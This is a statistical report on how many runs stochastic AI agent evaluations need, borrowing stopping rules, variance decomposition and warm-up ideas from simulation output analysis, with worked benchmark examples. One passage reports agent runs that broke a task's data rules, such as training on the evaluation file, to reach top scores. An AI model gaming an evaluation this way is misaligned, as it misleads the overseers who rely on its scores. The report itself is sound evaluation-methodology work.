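# How many runs a stochastic AI agent needs: stopping rules and warm-up removal from simulation statistics

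## The two problems of simulation output and their counterparts in agent evaluation

Simulation output analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the results of random computer simulations. Engineers simulate a factory, a bank or a telephone network when experiments on the real thing would cost too much or take too long. In the simulation, customers arrive and machines break down at random, so each run gives somewhat different numbers. The field has studied two questions for decades: how much data is enough, and which data from the start of a run should be discarded because they still reflect how the run began.

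An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use software tools and work through a task in many steps. Agents also give different results from run to run, so evaluating them raises the first question and sometimes the second.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For three older models, AISI made 15 attempts of up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 that could go on to the full 100 million.

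With three successes in ten attempts, the standard exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported six successes in ten for a newer version of the same model. If two equally good versions made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37 percent of the time. AISI had other evidence that the newer version was stronger, because it also solved a second network that no model had solved before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two later models that beat a harder network in every completed run, but that progress doesn't change how uncertain the earlier ten-attempt results are.

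Anyone evaluating an agent has to decide whether to pay for more runs, and the price of a run varies widely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, estimated from list prices that one machine-learning job cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with another agent using the same model. They ran each setup in their main experiments 52 times, which at those prices would cost about $4 with the first agent and about $97 with the second.

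### A bank that closes and a network that does not

How an analyst treats a simulation depends first on whether its runs have a natural end. *Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output Data* (Law, 2004) gives the example of a bank with five tellers and one queue. The bank opens at nine and locks its doors at five, and the tellers then serve everyone still inside. Each simulated day is one run, or replication. In a terminating simulation, as Law calls it, the analyst chooses the ending event before the first run, though its timing may vary from day to day. The analyst doesn't need to correct for the bank being empty at nine, because real banks also open empty and the quiet first minutes are part of the day being studied.

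A communication network, by contrast, may run continuously, with no event to end the simulation. *Review of Advanced Methods for Simulation Output Analysis* (Alexopoulos and Kim, 2005) describes one whose engineers want the mean delay of a data packet long after the network was switched on. A steady-state simulation estimates this kind of long-run average, which no longer depends on the starting conditions. But the program has to start somewhere, usually with empty queues, so the first packets get through faster than later ones and bias the estimate. This opening stretch is the warm-up phase, and the usual remedy is to delete its data. Alexopoulos and Kim point out that extra runs do not remove the bias, because every new run begins with it.

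The choice between the two types can greatly change the answer. *Statistical Analysis of the Output Data from Terminating Simulations* (Law, 1978) uses a single-server queue in which one customer arrives per unit of time on average and the server is busy 90 percent of the time in the long run. If the queue starts empty, the first 25 customers wait an average of 2.12 time units. The long-run average wait, by the textbook formula, is 8.1 time units. Both numbers are correct, but they are values of different estimands, the exact quantities an analyst wants to estimate.

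Whether a simulation is terminating or steady-state therefore depends more on the analyst's question than on the system. Law's 1978 example is a telephone exchange that is always open. Because the call rate varies by hour, a single long-run distribution probably does not exist, but an analyst can still run a terminating simulation of the peak period. After talking to a large number of practitioners, Law concluded that a significant share of real simulations were terminating, although the research literature at the time dealt almost only with the steady state.

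Most agent evaluations are terminating too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) took its measurements on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent tries to repair a reported software fault and automated tests decide whether the repair works. A run ends when the agent submits its repair or uses up its budget, and the result is a single pass or fail. The bank example in the textbook chapter *Analysis of Finite Horizon Simulations* produces the same kind of result. It records once per simulated day whether anyone is still inside at five o'clock, and the average of those yes/no records over many days estimates a probability.

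An evaluation of an agent that runs a business for months may still have a fixed end, unlike the network that never closes. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock and haggling with suppliers. The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, and the headline figure is an average over five runs per model. The evaluation has a fixed start and end, and money lost in the first week counts, so deleting the first month as warm-up would change the estimand. A company that wants to leave such an agent in charge indefinitely would need to know something different, such as the average monthly profit once the business has settled down. The opening weeks might well be unrepresentative of that average, so warm-up removal becomes relevant, provided that the business does settle down.

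### From a few runs to an interval

Law's 2004 paper lists the average wait in the queue, in minutes, on each of five simulated days at the bank: 1.53, 1.66, 1.24, 2.34 and 2.86. Their mean, x̄, is 1.93 minutes.

The variance, s², measures how far the days differ from one another. It is the sum of the squared distances of each day from the mean, divided by one less than the number of days, which here gives 0.435. Its square root, the standard deviation s, is 0.66 minutes and is easier to read because it has the same units as the data. The standard error, s/√n for n runs, estimates how far a mean of n runs typically lies from the true mean. Here it is 0.66/√5, or 0.30 minutes.

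A confidence interval puts a margin of a few standard errors on both sides of the mean:

x̄ ± t · s/√n

The multiplier t comes from a standard table (Student's t distribution) and depends on the confidence level and on n. For 95 percent confidence and five runs, it is 2.78. With many runs it falls towards 1.96, because s becomes a more reliable estimate. The bank's interval is therefore 1.93 ± 0.82 minutes, or 1.11 to 2.75 minutes, where 0.82 is the half-width. The fifth day, at 2.86 minutes, lies outside the interval, which is not a problem because the interval is for the mean over all the days the simulation could produce, and individual days vary much more widely.

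The half-width shrinks with the square root of n, so four times as many runs cut it roughly in half. To get from ±0.82 minutes to ±0.1, the analyst would need about 170 simulated days, if s stays the same. Nobody knows s beforehand, so simulation analysts use stopping rules, under which they recompute the interval as runs come in and stop once it is narrow enough.

The "95 percent" describes the procedure. Law explains that if 100 people each ran the whole experiment independently, about 95 of their intervals should contain the true mean. The share that actually does is called the coverage, and it can fall below the stated, or nominal, level. Coverage equals the nominal level when the run results follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, and comes close to it for other distributions when n is large. With few runs and lopsided results, it can be far from nominal. In the 1978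 report, Law repeated whole experiments 500 times at a nominal 90 percent. For the single-server queue, five runs per experiment gave 88 percent coverage. For the lifetime of a three-component device, where a few runs last far longer than the rest, five runs gave 71 percent, and even forty runs gave only 84 percent.

Pass/fail results need care for the same reason. If a success is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean is the success rate. For AISI's three successes in ten, the t formula gives 30 percent plus or minus 35 percentage points, an interval that begins below zero. The exact binomial calculation, which produced the figures of 7 and 65 percent, avoids this. The t formula suits results that are averages or totals over a long run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) applies it to such results from a simulated internet forum whose members are language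 models, with 30 runs of 30 simulated days each and 99 percent intervals.

### Independence, steady state and ergodicity

Runs are independent when the result of one does not change the probabilities for any other. The formula requires independent runs, and simulations produce them by using fresh random numbers for each run. Observations within a run usually depend on one another. If one customer waits a long time, the next probably will too, so a hundred waits from one day contain less information than results from a hundred separate days. An analyst who puts those waits into the formula will usually get an interval that is too narrow. The dependence is even more obvious between an agent's steps, because the model usually reads the record of its earlier actions before choosing the next one.

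Separate runs of an agent are independent if nothing carries over between them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave every run its own container, an isolated computing environment. The model provider's systems are harder to control. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) warns that the provider might reuse stored results or change its service during the experiment, and either would violate the independence assumption.

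A process is in steady state when the distribution of its output no longer changes with time. The output still fluctuates. Some packets are delayed longer than others, but the chance of a delay above any given length is the same from one hour to the next. Law's definition for simulations also requires that the process approach the same distribution from every starting condition.

A process is ergodic when the average over one long run equals the average over many runs. A process can be in steady state without being ergodic. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each run decides whether a machine makes 10 or 20 parts an hour for that whole run. The machine is in steady state because the distribution of its output is the same at every hour, with an equal chance of 10 or 20. The average across many runs is 15, but each run averages either 10 or 20, however long it lasts. The variance of these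 long-term averages, called the between-run variance, does not shrink with longer runs and can be detected only by making more runs.

There is some reason to worry about this with agents. In the first version of the vending machine benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2025), even the best model of the time had runs that failed badly. Typically the agent misread its situation, for example by treating an order as delivered before it had arrived, and then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the job. If an agent trades well indefinitely in some runs but stalls permanently in others, one long run is a poor guide to the rest. Analysts have tests for whether a process behaves this way.

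### Matching the terms

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, have already connected a statistical tool called MultiVeStA to a simulation of neighbourhood segregation in which a language model makes one resident's judgements about its neighbours. MultiVeStA can analyse a simulation both at given points in time and in the steady state, but they used only the first kind of analysis.

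Simulation terms don't all apply neatly to agents, and "random seed" is the hardest to carry over. A simulation generates all its random numbers from one starting number, the seed, so using the same seed again reproduces the run exactly. An agent's randomness comes mainly from sampling, in which the model picks each token by a weighted random draw, and evaluators often cannot reproduce those draws. Bjarnason and colleagues set the sampling randomness to zero, and the scores still varied because the serving software and the environment add variation too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka numbered their runs with seeds, but their code never uses the numbers.

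Model time, the clock inside a simulation, corresponds to agent steps, where one step is a response from the model and whatever the environment returns. Bjarnason and colleagues use "run" both for one attempt at one task and for one round of attempts at all 500 tasks in the benchmark. In this report, a run is a single attempt at one task from a fresh start, and a round of all the tasks is a benchmark pass.

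| Simulation term | Agent evaluation term | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Run | Some papers use "run" for a whole benchmark pass |
| Random seed | Sampling randomness | A seed replays a simulation exactly; an agent's run often cannot be replayed |
| Model time (hours, customers served) | Agent steps | Steps differ in length and cost |
| Initial conditions | Prompt, files and memory at the start | The provider may change the model's service between runs |
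| Terminating event | Task handed in or budget spent | A larger budget can change the success rate |

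## How much agent scores vary, and what repetition can reduce

Much of the variation between an agent's runs comes from choosing tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the serving software always picks the most probable token, so two runs from the same start should be identical.

Even at temperature 0, a model's output often differs between runs because computers round numbers. When a processor adds three numbers, the rounded total can depend on which two it adds first, and that order changes with the hardware and with how many requests the processor handles together. The errors are usually too small to matter, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with similar probabilities. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91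 percent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 percent in another. They tested small models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups. One model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. When they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit, the standard deviation fell to zero.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't make that switch. The provider processes their requests in batches with other people's. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this batching as a primary reason hosted models' answers vary at temperature 0.

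Tools and the environment add more variation, since a web service may respond slowly or a busy machine may run out of memory. Some of these effects push every run in the same direction, and repetition doesn't reduce those. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that an agent scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, when its containers had no resource limits than when they had strict ones. Running the benchmark a hundred times under strict limits would estimate the strict-limit score very precisely, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the limits.

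Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that tests of customer-service agents often need a second language model to play the customer. This simulated customer's replies also vary, and another model may grade the results. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran a tool-use benchmark three times, each with a fresh environment and simulated user, and the scores of two models had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. Regrading fixed transcripts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.8 points, so the grader may account for much of the variation. These estimates are all rough because each comes from only three repeats.

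### Ten passes over the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of these sources on SWE-bench Verified, except for simulated users and model graders, which the benchmark doesn't have. They tested each of three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and keep it working) at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total.

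Across ten passes of each configuration, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best pass beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent under identical settings, so a developer who made a single pass could have published either number.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier, and for one agent the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. It also changed how many tasks some agents solved. With the same scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at temperature 0.

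Runs of the same agent diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview on that scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the task was to make a class in the web framework Django easier to loop over. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

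Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify this variation, but they did not test that. Runs that produce different text can still have the same result. A pass/fail result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25 however long the run lasts.

OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability meaningfully because of design flaws and contamination (models may have been trained on its tasks). The benchmark can still show how much an agent's scores vary across repeated passes, though an agent might solve memorised tasks more consistently than new ones.

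### Variance between tasks and within a task

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the agent makes m independent runs on each. The agent's success probability differs from task to task. The evaluator wants the average of these probabilities over all tasks of the same kind, including the many not in the benchmark.

The agent's observed success rate on one task can miss that average for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than most, and σ_B² is the variance of success probabilities between tasks. The agent may also have been lucky or unlucky in its m runs. The variance of a single run is p(1 − p) for a task with success probability p, and σ_W² is the average of this within-task variance over all tasks. Averaging m runs divides it by m. The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over N independently chosen tasks divides the sum by N:

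Var(score) = σ_B²/N + σ_W²/(Nm)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this decomposition for language model evaluations. More runs per task shrink only the second term. If the N tasks are the whole population of interest, such as the forty jobs a company wants done, only the second term remains because the tasks are not a sample.

For example, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4 percent over ten passes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. All ten passes used the same 500 tasks, so their scores differed only through the second term with m = 1. That makes σ_W²/500 equal to 0.015², so σ_W² is about 0.113. One run on a randomly chosen task is a pass/fail result with a pass probability of 0.344, so its total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226. Subtracting σ_W² leaves about 0.113 for σ_B² as well.

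| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error for all tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.65 points | 0.67 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.6 points | 0.47 points |
| 250 | 10 | 2,500 | 2.2 points | 0.67 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.95 points | 0.67 points |

With 500 tasks, more passes cannot reduce the standard error of the agent's estimated score on all tasks of this kind below 1.5 points. Five passes give a 95 percent interval of about ±3.2 points for that score and ±1.3 points for the score on the 500 tasks themselves.

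The standard deviation of 1.5 points is an estimate from ten passes. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.7 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends instead calculating the variance within each task and averaging across tasks. In a simulated example with 100 tasks and five runs of each, the estimate from whole-pass scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks.

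The formula also assumes that chance affects each task independently, which may not be true of some benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 passes of one configuration over 95 tool-use tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a mean of 69.4 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If tasks were independent, the true standard deviation at that mean could be at most 4.7 points, and only if every task had the same chance of success. Chance could explain the gap between 4.7 and 5.4, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which makes the expected standard deviation smaller and the gap larger. Something therefore probably shifted many results in a pass together. One possible cause is the model grader, which wrote new criteria for each pass. A slow server could have a similar effect.

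### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, σ_B²/(σ_B² + σ_W²). It is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run and 0 if all tasks are equally difficult. In the DeepSWE-preview example it is 0.5.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated it from 64 runs per question. They used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, which call for reasoning and tools at three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. On GAIA, two OpenAI models with web search gave these results:

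| GAIA level | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o intraclass correlation | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a higher value as a more consistent agent, and conclude that GPT-5 is both more capable and more reliable on level 3. But their figures imply that GPT-5's results varied more from run to run, with a within-task variance of about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has a low correlation because it failed nearly every task, which left little variance between tasks. Because the ratio can mislead in this way, an evaluator planning the number of runs should look at the two variances separately.

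They also advise 8 to 16 runs per question for a stable correlation on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimated correlation fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Much of that fall probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed task averages as σ_B². With m runs per question, random variation between runs adds σ_W²/m to that variance, which inflates the estimate when m is small. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* subtracts this extra term. Its estimates from two or three runs on half of its coding problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

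### When more tasks are worth more than more runs

Spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks always gives a better estimate for tasks in general, as long as the new tasks come from the same population. The total Nm is fixed, so the second term of the variance does not change, while the first shrinks as N grows. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where σ_B² is five times σ_W², 100 tasks with 4 runs each have a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

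New tasks cost money too, because someone has to write them and check that the grading works. If a new task costs c_task and a run costs c_run, the best number of runs per task in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* is

m* = √(σ_W² · c_task / (σ_B² · c_run))

When the two variances are equal, as in the DeepSWE-preview example, and adding a task costs as much as 25 runs, five runs per task is best. If a run costs as much as a new task, which is possible for agents that work for hours, one run per task is best.

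To measure how much unlimited repetition could help, the same paper tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. About 80 percent of the problems were solved in every run or in none, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14 percent, and no model's by more than 23 percent. Each run was a single answer generated at a low temperature. For the DeepSWE-preview example, the limit is still only 29 percent.

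Evaluators who repeat their runs can still easily get the interval around a score wrong. Treating 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should be for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on those 99 problems.

Repetition helps more when an evaluator compares two agents on the same tasks. A task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other, so subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Wang found that the remaining variance between tasks was typically smaller than the variance between repeated answers to the same task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference a paired comparison could establish was about 8 points with one answer per problem, and between 2 and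 4 points when many answers were averaged.

When an evaluation has only one task, such as getting through a particular simulated company network, evaluators can reduce uncertainty about how often the agent succeeds only by running it more times.

### Fixing the number of runs in advance

A power calculation gives the number of runs before the first one starts, whereas a stopping rule decides as the results come in. The power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80 percent power and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each agent needs about

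m = 2 × (2.8 × s/Δ)²

passes, where s is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false alarm risk, and 0.84, for the power.

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations among their configurations:

| Difference to detect | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
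| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 passes | 9 passes | 13 passes |
| 5 points | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |

Halving the difference takes four times as many passes. The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats s as known, and nobody can estimate s from a single pass.

These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, because s contains no variance between tasks. Miller gives a formula that includes it. With equal numbers of runs and equal within-task variances, the smallest difference that N tasks can detect is

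Δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + 2σ_W²/m)/N)

where ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities. Setting ω² to zero recovers the formula for passes. Suppose that both agents have the variances from the DeepSWE-preview example and that their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. Then ω² is about 0.045. Nine passes can detect a 2-point difference on the 500 tasks, but for tasks of this kind in general the smallest detectable difference is 3.3 points. Even unlimited passes would only bring it to 2.7. Detecting 2 points with nine runs per task would take nearly 1,400 tasks.

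Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task, so they had no variance between tasks. Their agents received working code that trains a program to predict whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and each run could try 40 experiments to improve that code. They scored the resulting program on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting code scored 0.715.

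One study ran three agents with two models each, 52 times per pairing, for 312 runs in all. The median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' means. When the study compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. By a power calculation, detecting the widest gap between agents would take 39 runs per agent on one model and 113 on another. These counts are too low because the gaps were picked as the largest after the data had been seen. The study recommends planning enough runs to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision.

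These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the evaluation file. Those runs included the seven highest-scoring in the study. Keeping them would raise the median standard deviation to 0.0133 and increase the required number of runs by about half, so an evaluator needs to decide which runs are valid before calculating how many are needed.

### At least one success, or success every time

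Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. It suits users who can try an agent several times and keep whichever result works. Users who need the agent to work every time can use pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged in the same way. For a single task with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

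An evaluator can't calculate either measure from the benchmark's mean score alone. If DeepSWE-preview succeeded at its average rate of 34.4 percent on every task, its pass@5 would be 88 percent and its pass^5 would be 0.5 percent. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

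They estimated both from the number of successes, c, in m runs of each task:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k)/C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. If an agent succeeds in six of ten runs on a task, there are 252 ways to pick five runs, and six of those choices contain only successes. The task therefore contributes 6/252, or 2.4 percent, to pass^5. It contributes 100 percent to pass@5, because only four runs failed and any five runs must include at least one success.

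One run per task is enough to estimate the mean score, since luck averages out over many tasks. Estimating success over k runs requires at least k runs of the same task, and with exactly k, each task gives only one yes-or-no result. More runs per task give many overlapping groups of k, which makes the estimate steadier.

For a single task, raising the success rate p to a power also magnifies any error in it. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the standard error of its success rate is 3 points. The estimated chance of ten successes in a row is 35 percent, with a standard error of about 12 points. The relative error in p^k is about k times that in p, so estimating p^k with the same relative precision as p takes roughly k² times as many runs.

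Getting a good result from an agent can take far fewer runs than measuring its performance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took three attempts that obeyed the rules and picked the best one using data the agents were allowed to see. This raised the median AUC on the unseen flights by 0.0081, which is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst pairings. Three runs of each pairing were not enough to rank the pairings reliably.

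## Stopping when the confidence interval is narrow enough

To measure an agent's mean score to within a precision target δ, an evaluator can set the half-width equal to δ and solve for the number of runs:

n = z²σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the true variance of a single run's result, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.80 on one task. The variance is 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16, so estimating the rate to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes about 246 runs.

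The evaluator can't do this calculation in advance, because σ² depends on the agent's unknown success rate. An agent with a true rate of 0.95 would need only 73 runs, and one with a rate of 0.50 would need 385. Pass/fail results vary most at 0.50, so 385 runs are always enough, but that is 139 more than the 0.80 agent needs. A score in dollars, like the final balance of the vending machine business, has no obvious upper limit on its variance, so the evaluator can't choose a number of runs in advance that is sure to be enough.

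One way to choose the number of runs is to predict it from a first batch. *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas* (Law, 2023) simulates 100 days at a motor vehicle office. The queue never exceeds 16 people on 70 of them, so the estimated probability of such a day is 0.70 ± 0.09. (Law labels the interval 90 percent, but 0.09 is the half-width at 95 percent.) Because the half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, reaching ±0.05 should take about (0.09/0.05)² × 100, or 324 days. A stopping rule also updates the variance estimate as the runs come in.

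### The basic rule

1. Make n₀ runs.
2. Compute the mean and the half-width from all the runs so far.
3. If the half-width is at most δ, stop and report the interval.
4. Otherwise make one more run and return to step 2.

An evaluation of the 0.80 agent that starts with 20 runs might go like this, with the t formula for the half-width:

| Runs so far | Successes | Estimated rate | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
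| 20 | 16 | 0.800 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 79 | 0.790 | 0.081 |
| 200 | 162 | 0.810 | 0.055 |
| 240 | 194 | 0.808 | 0.0502 |
| 241 | 195 | 0.809 | 0.04997 |

The evaluator stops after run 241 and reports 0.81 ± 0.05. Under this stopping rule the number of runs is also random, so another evaluation of the same agent would stop at a different point.

*Using Sequential Sampling Methods on a Finite Horizon Simulation*, a textbook section, applies the rule to the average time a simulated process spends on making and inspection. A pilot of ten runs gave two predictions of the number of runs needed for a half-width of one minute, 219 and 292. The second is a third larger because it uses the t multiplier for ten runs, 2.26, instead of the normal multiplier, 1.96. The rule stopped at 280 runs.

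A stopping rule's target can refer to the interval's half-width or its full width, so comparing two rules requires checking which one each uses. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, stops when the full width falls to 0.05, so the half-width δ is 0.025. By the formula above, the 0.80 agent would need about 984 runs at that target, four times as many as at ±0.05.

Stopping early can make most of the planned trials unnecessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian rule rather than the width of a confidence interval. Its language model evaluations with continuous scores ended after 54 to 142 of 2,000 planned trials, with scores close to those from the full 2,000.

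### Stein's two stages

The oldest solution checks the data only once. Charles Stein introduced it in *A Two-Sample Test for a Linear Hypothesis* (1945). The evaluator makes n₀ runs, calculates their variance s₀², and then sets the total number of runs to

N = t²s₀²/δ², rounded up, or n₀ if that is larger

where t is the multiplier for n₀ runs. After making the remaining N − n₀ runs, the evaluator reports the mean of all N runs, plus or minus δ.

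If the results follow a normal distribution, the coverage is at least 95 percent for every δ. The mean and variance of a normal sample are independent, so the first-stage variance is unrelated to whether the first-stage mean is too high or too low, and choosing N from the variance doesn't bias the mean. Pass/fail results lack this independence because their variance is a function of the success rate, so a lucky first stage distorts the estimates of both the mean and the variance.

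The method can also call for more runs than necessary, and the number can vary widely with the pilot's results. A pilot of 20 runs on the 0.80 agent would have between 14 and 18 successes about 84 percent of the time. Stein's formula gives 388 runs for 14 successes, 296 for 16, and only 167 for 18. Even on normal data, a pilot of ten leads to about a third more runs than necessary on average, because the multiplier stays at 2.26 however small δ is. *High-Confident Nonparametric Fixed-Width Uncertainty Intervals and Applications to Projected High-Dimensional Data* (2019) describes a remedy, which is to use a larger pilot when δ is smaller. For data that aren't normal, the pilot should have more than z/δ runs, or at least 40 for δ = 0.05.

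If an evaluator recomputes the half-width at the end instead of reporting the target δ, the result may still be larger than δ. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Confidence Interval for the Gini Index* (2026) found this in simulated household surveys, particularly with small pilot samples. When the half-width was checked continuously, it always ended below the target.

Stein's method is useful for agents mainly because it saves time. If a run takes two hours, 246 sequential runs take about three weeks. Stein's two stages take four hours if there are enough machines to do all the runs in each stage in parallel.

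### Chow and Robbins

Chow and Robbins (1965) analysed the purely sequential version, in which the evaluator checks after every run and uses all the data for both the variance and the mean. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, summarise the results for independent runs with a finite variance. As δ shrinks towards zero,

- the number of runs, divided by z²σ²/δ², approaches 1, and so does its average
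- the coverage approaches the nominal level.

So for a very small δ, the rule costs about as much as if the evaluator had known σ² from the start.

The rule needs a safeguard against stopping almost at once. If the first ten runs on the 0.80 agent all succeed, which happens 11 percent of the time, the sample variance is zero and so is the half-width. The usual fix is to add to the variance estimate a small amount that shrinks to zero as n grows, as *Sequential Stopping for Parallel Monte Carlo* (Glynn, 2019) does. If this amount is 1/n, even an unbroken series of successes gives a half-width of 1.96/n, so the evaluator can't stop before run 40. The expected number of runs for the 0.80 agent rises only from about 246 to about 252.

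Checking the interval after every run is rarely necessary. Liu (1997), in *Improving the fully sequential sampling scheme of Anscombe-Chow-Robbins*, proposed running an initial batch, then a limited number of further batches whose sizes depend on the data, and only the last runs one at a time. This takes about as many runs as the purely sequential rule but far fewer checks.

Another option is to plan a few checks and use a stricter confidence level at each. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) extends Stein's method in this way. Dividing the 5 percent error allowance equally among four checks raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.5, and the number of runs for the 0.80 agent from 246 to about 400. An equal split is too cautious for this example, since 385 runs suffice without any checks. The paper also gives a method for tuning the allowance to reduce the number of runs.

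*On non-asymptotic optimal stopping criteria in Monte Carlo simulations* (Bayer, Hoel and colleagues, 2013) describes a rule that doubles the sample at each check and discards the earlier data. When the half-width is small enough, the rule draws one more sample of the same size and calculates the reported mean from that sample alone, so the mean is independent of the decision to stop. For the 0.80 agent, starting from 20 runs, the rule would typically use samples of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 and then a final 320, or 940 runs in total. That may be fine for a simulation that takes a millisecond, but few people would pay for that many agent runs.

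### Relative precision

Choosing a fixed δ requires a rough idea of the scale of the results. An evaluator who doesn't know whether an agent will earn $500 or $50,000 may prefer a margin of 10 percent of whatever it earns. Under a relative rule, the evaluator stops when the half-width is at most γ times the absolute value of the estimated mean. *Choosing the number of replications*, a guide to the Python simulation package sim-tools, applies this rule to triage waiting times in a simulated treatment centre. After three runs the half-width was 121 percent of the mean, and reaching 10 percent took 145 runs.

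The margin is a share of the estimated mean, though, and the evaluator presumably cares about error as a share of the true mean. If the estimate is too high, the permitted half-width is too large as well. Writing μ for the true mean, an error of at most γ|x̄| means that

|x̄ − μ| ≤ γ|x̄| ≤ γ(|μ| + |x̄ − μ|)

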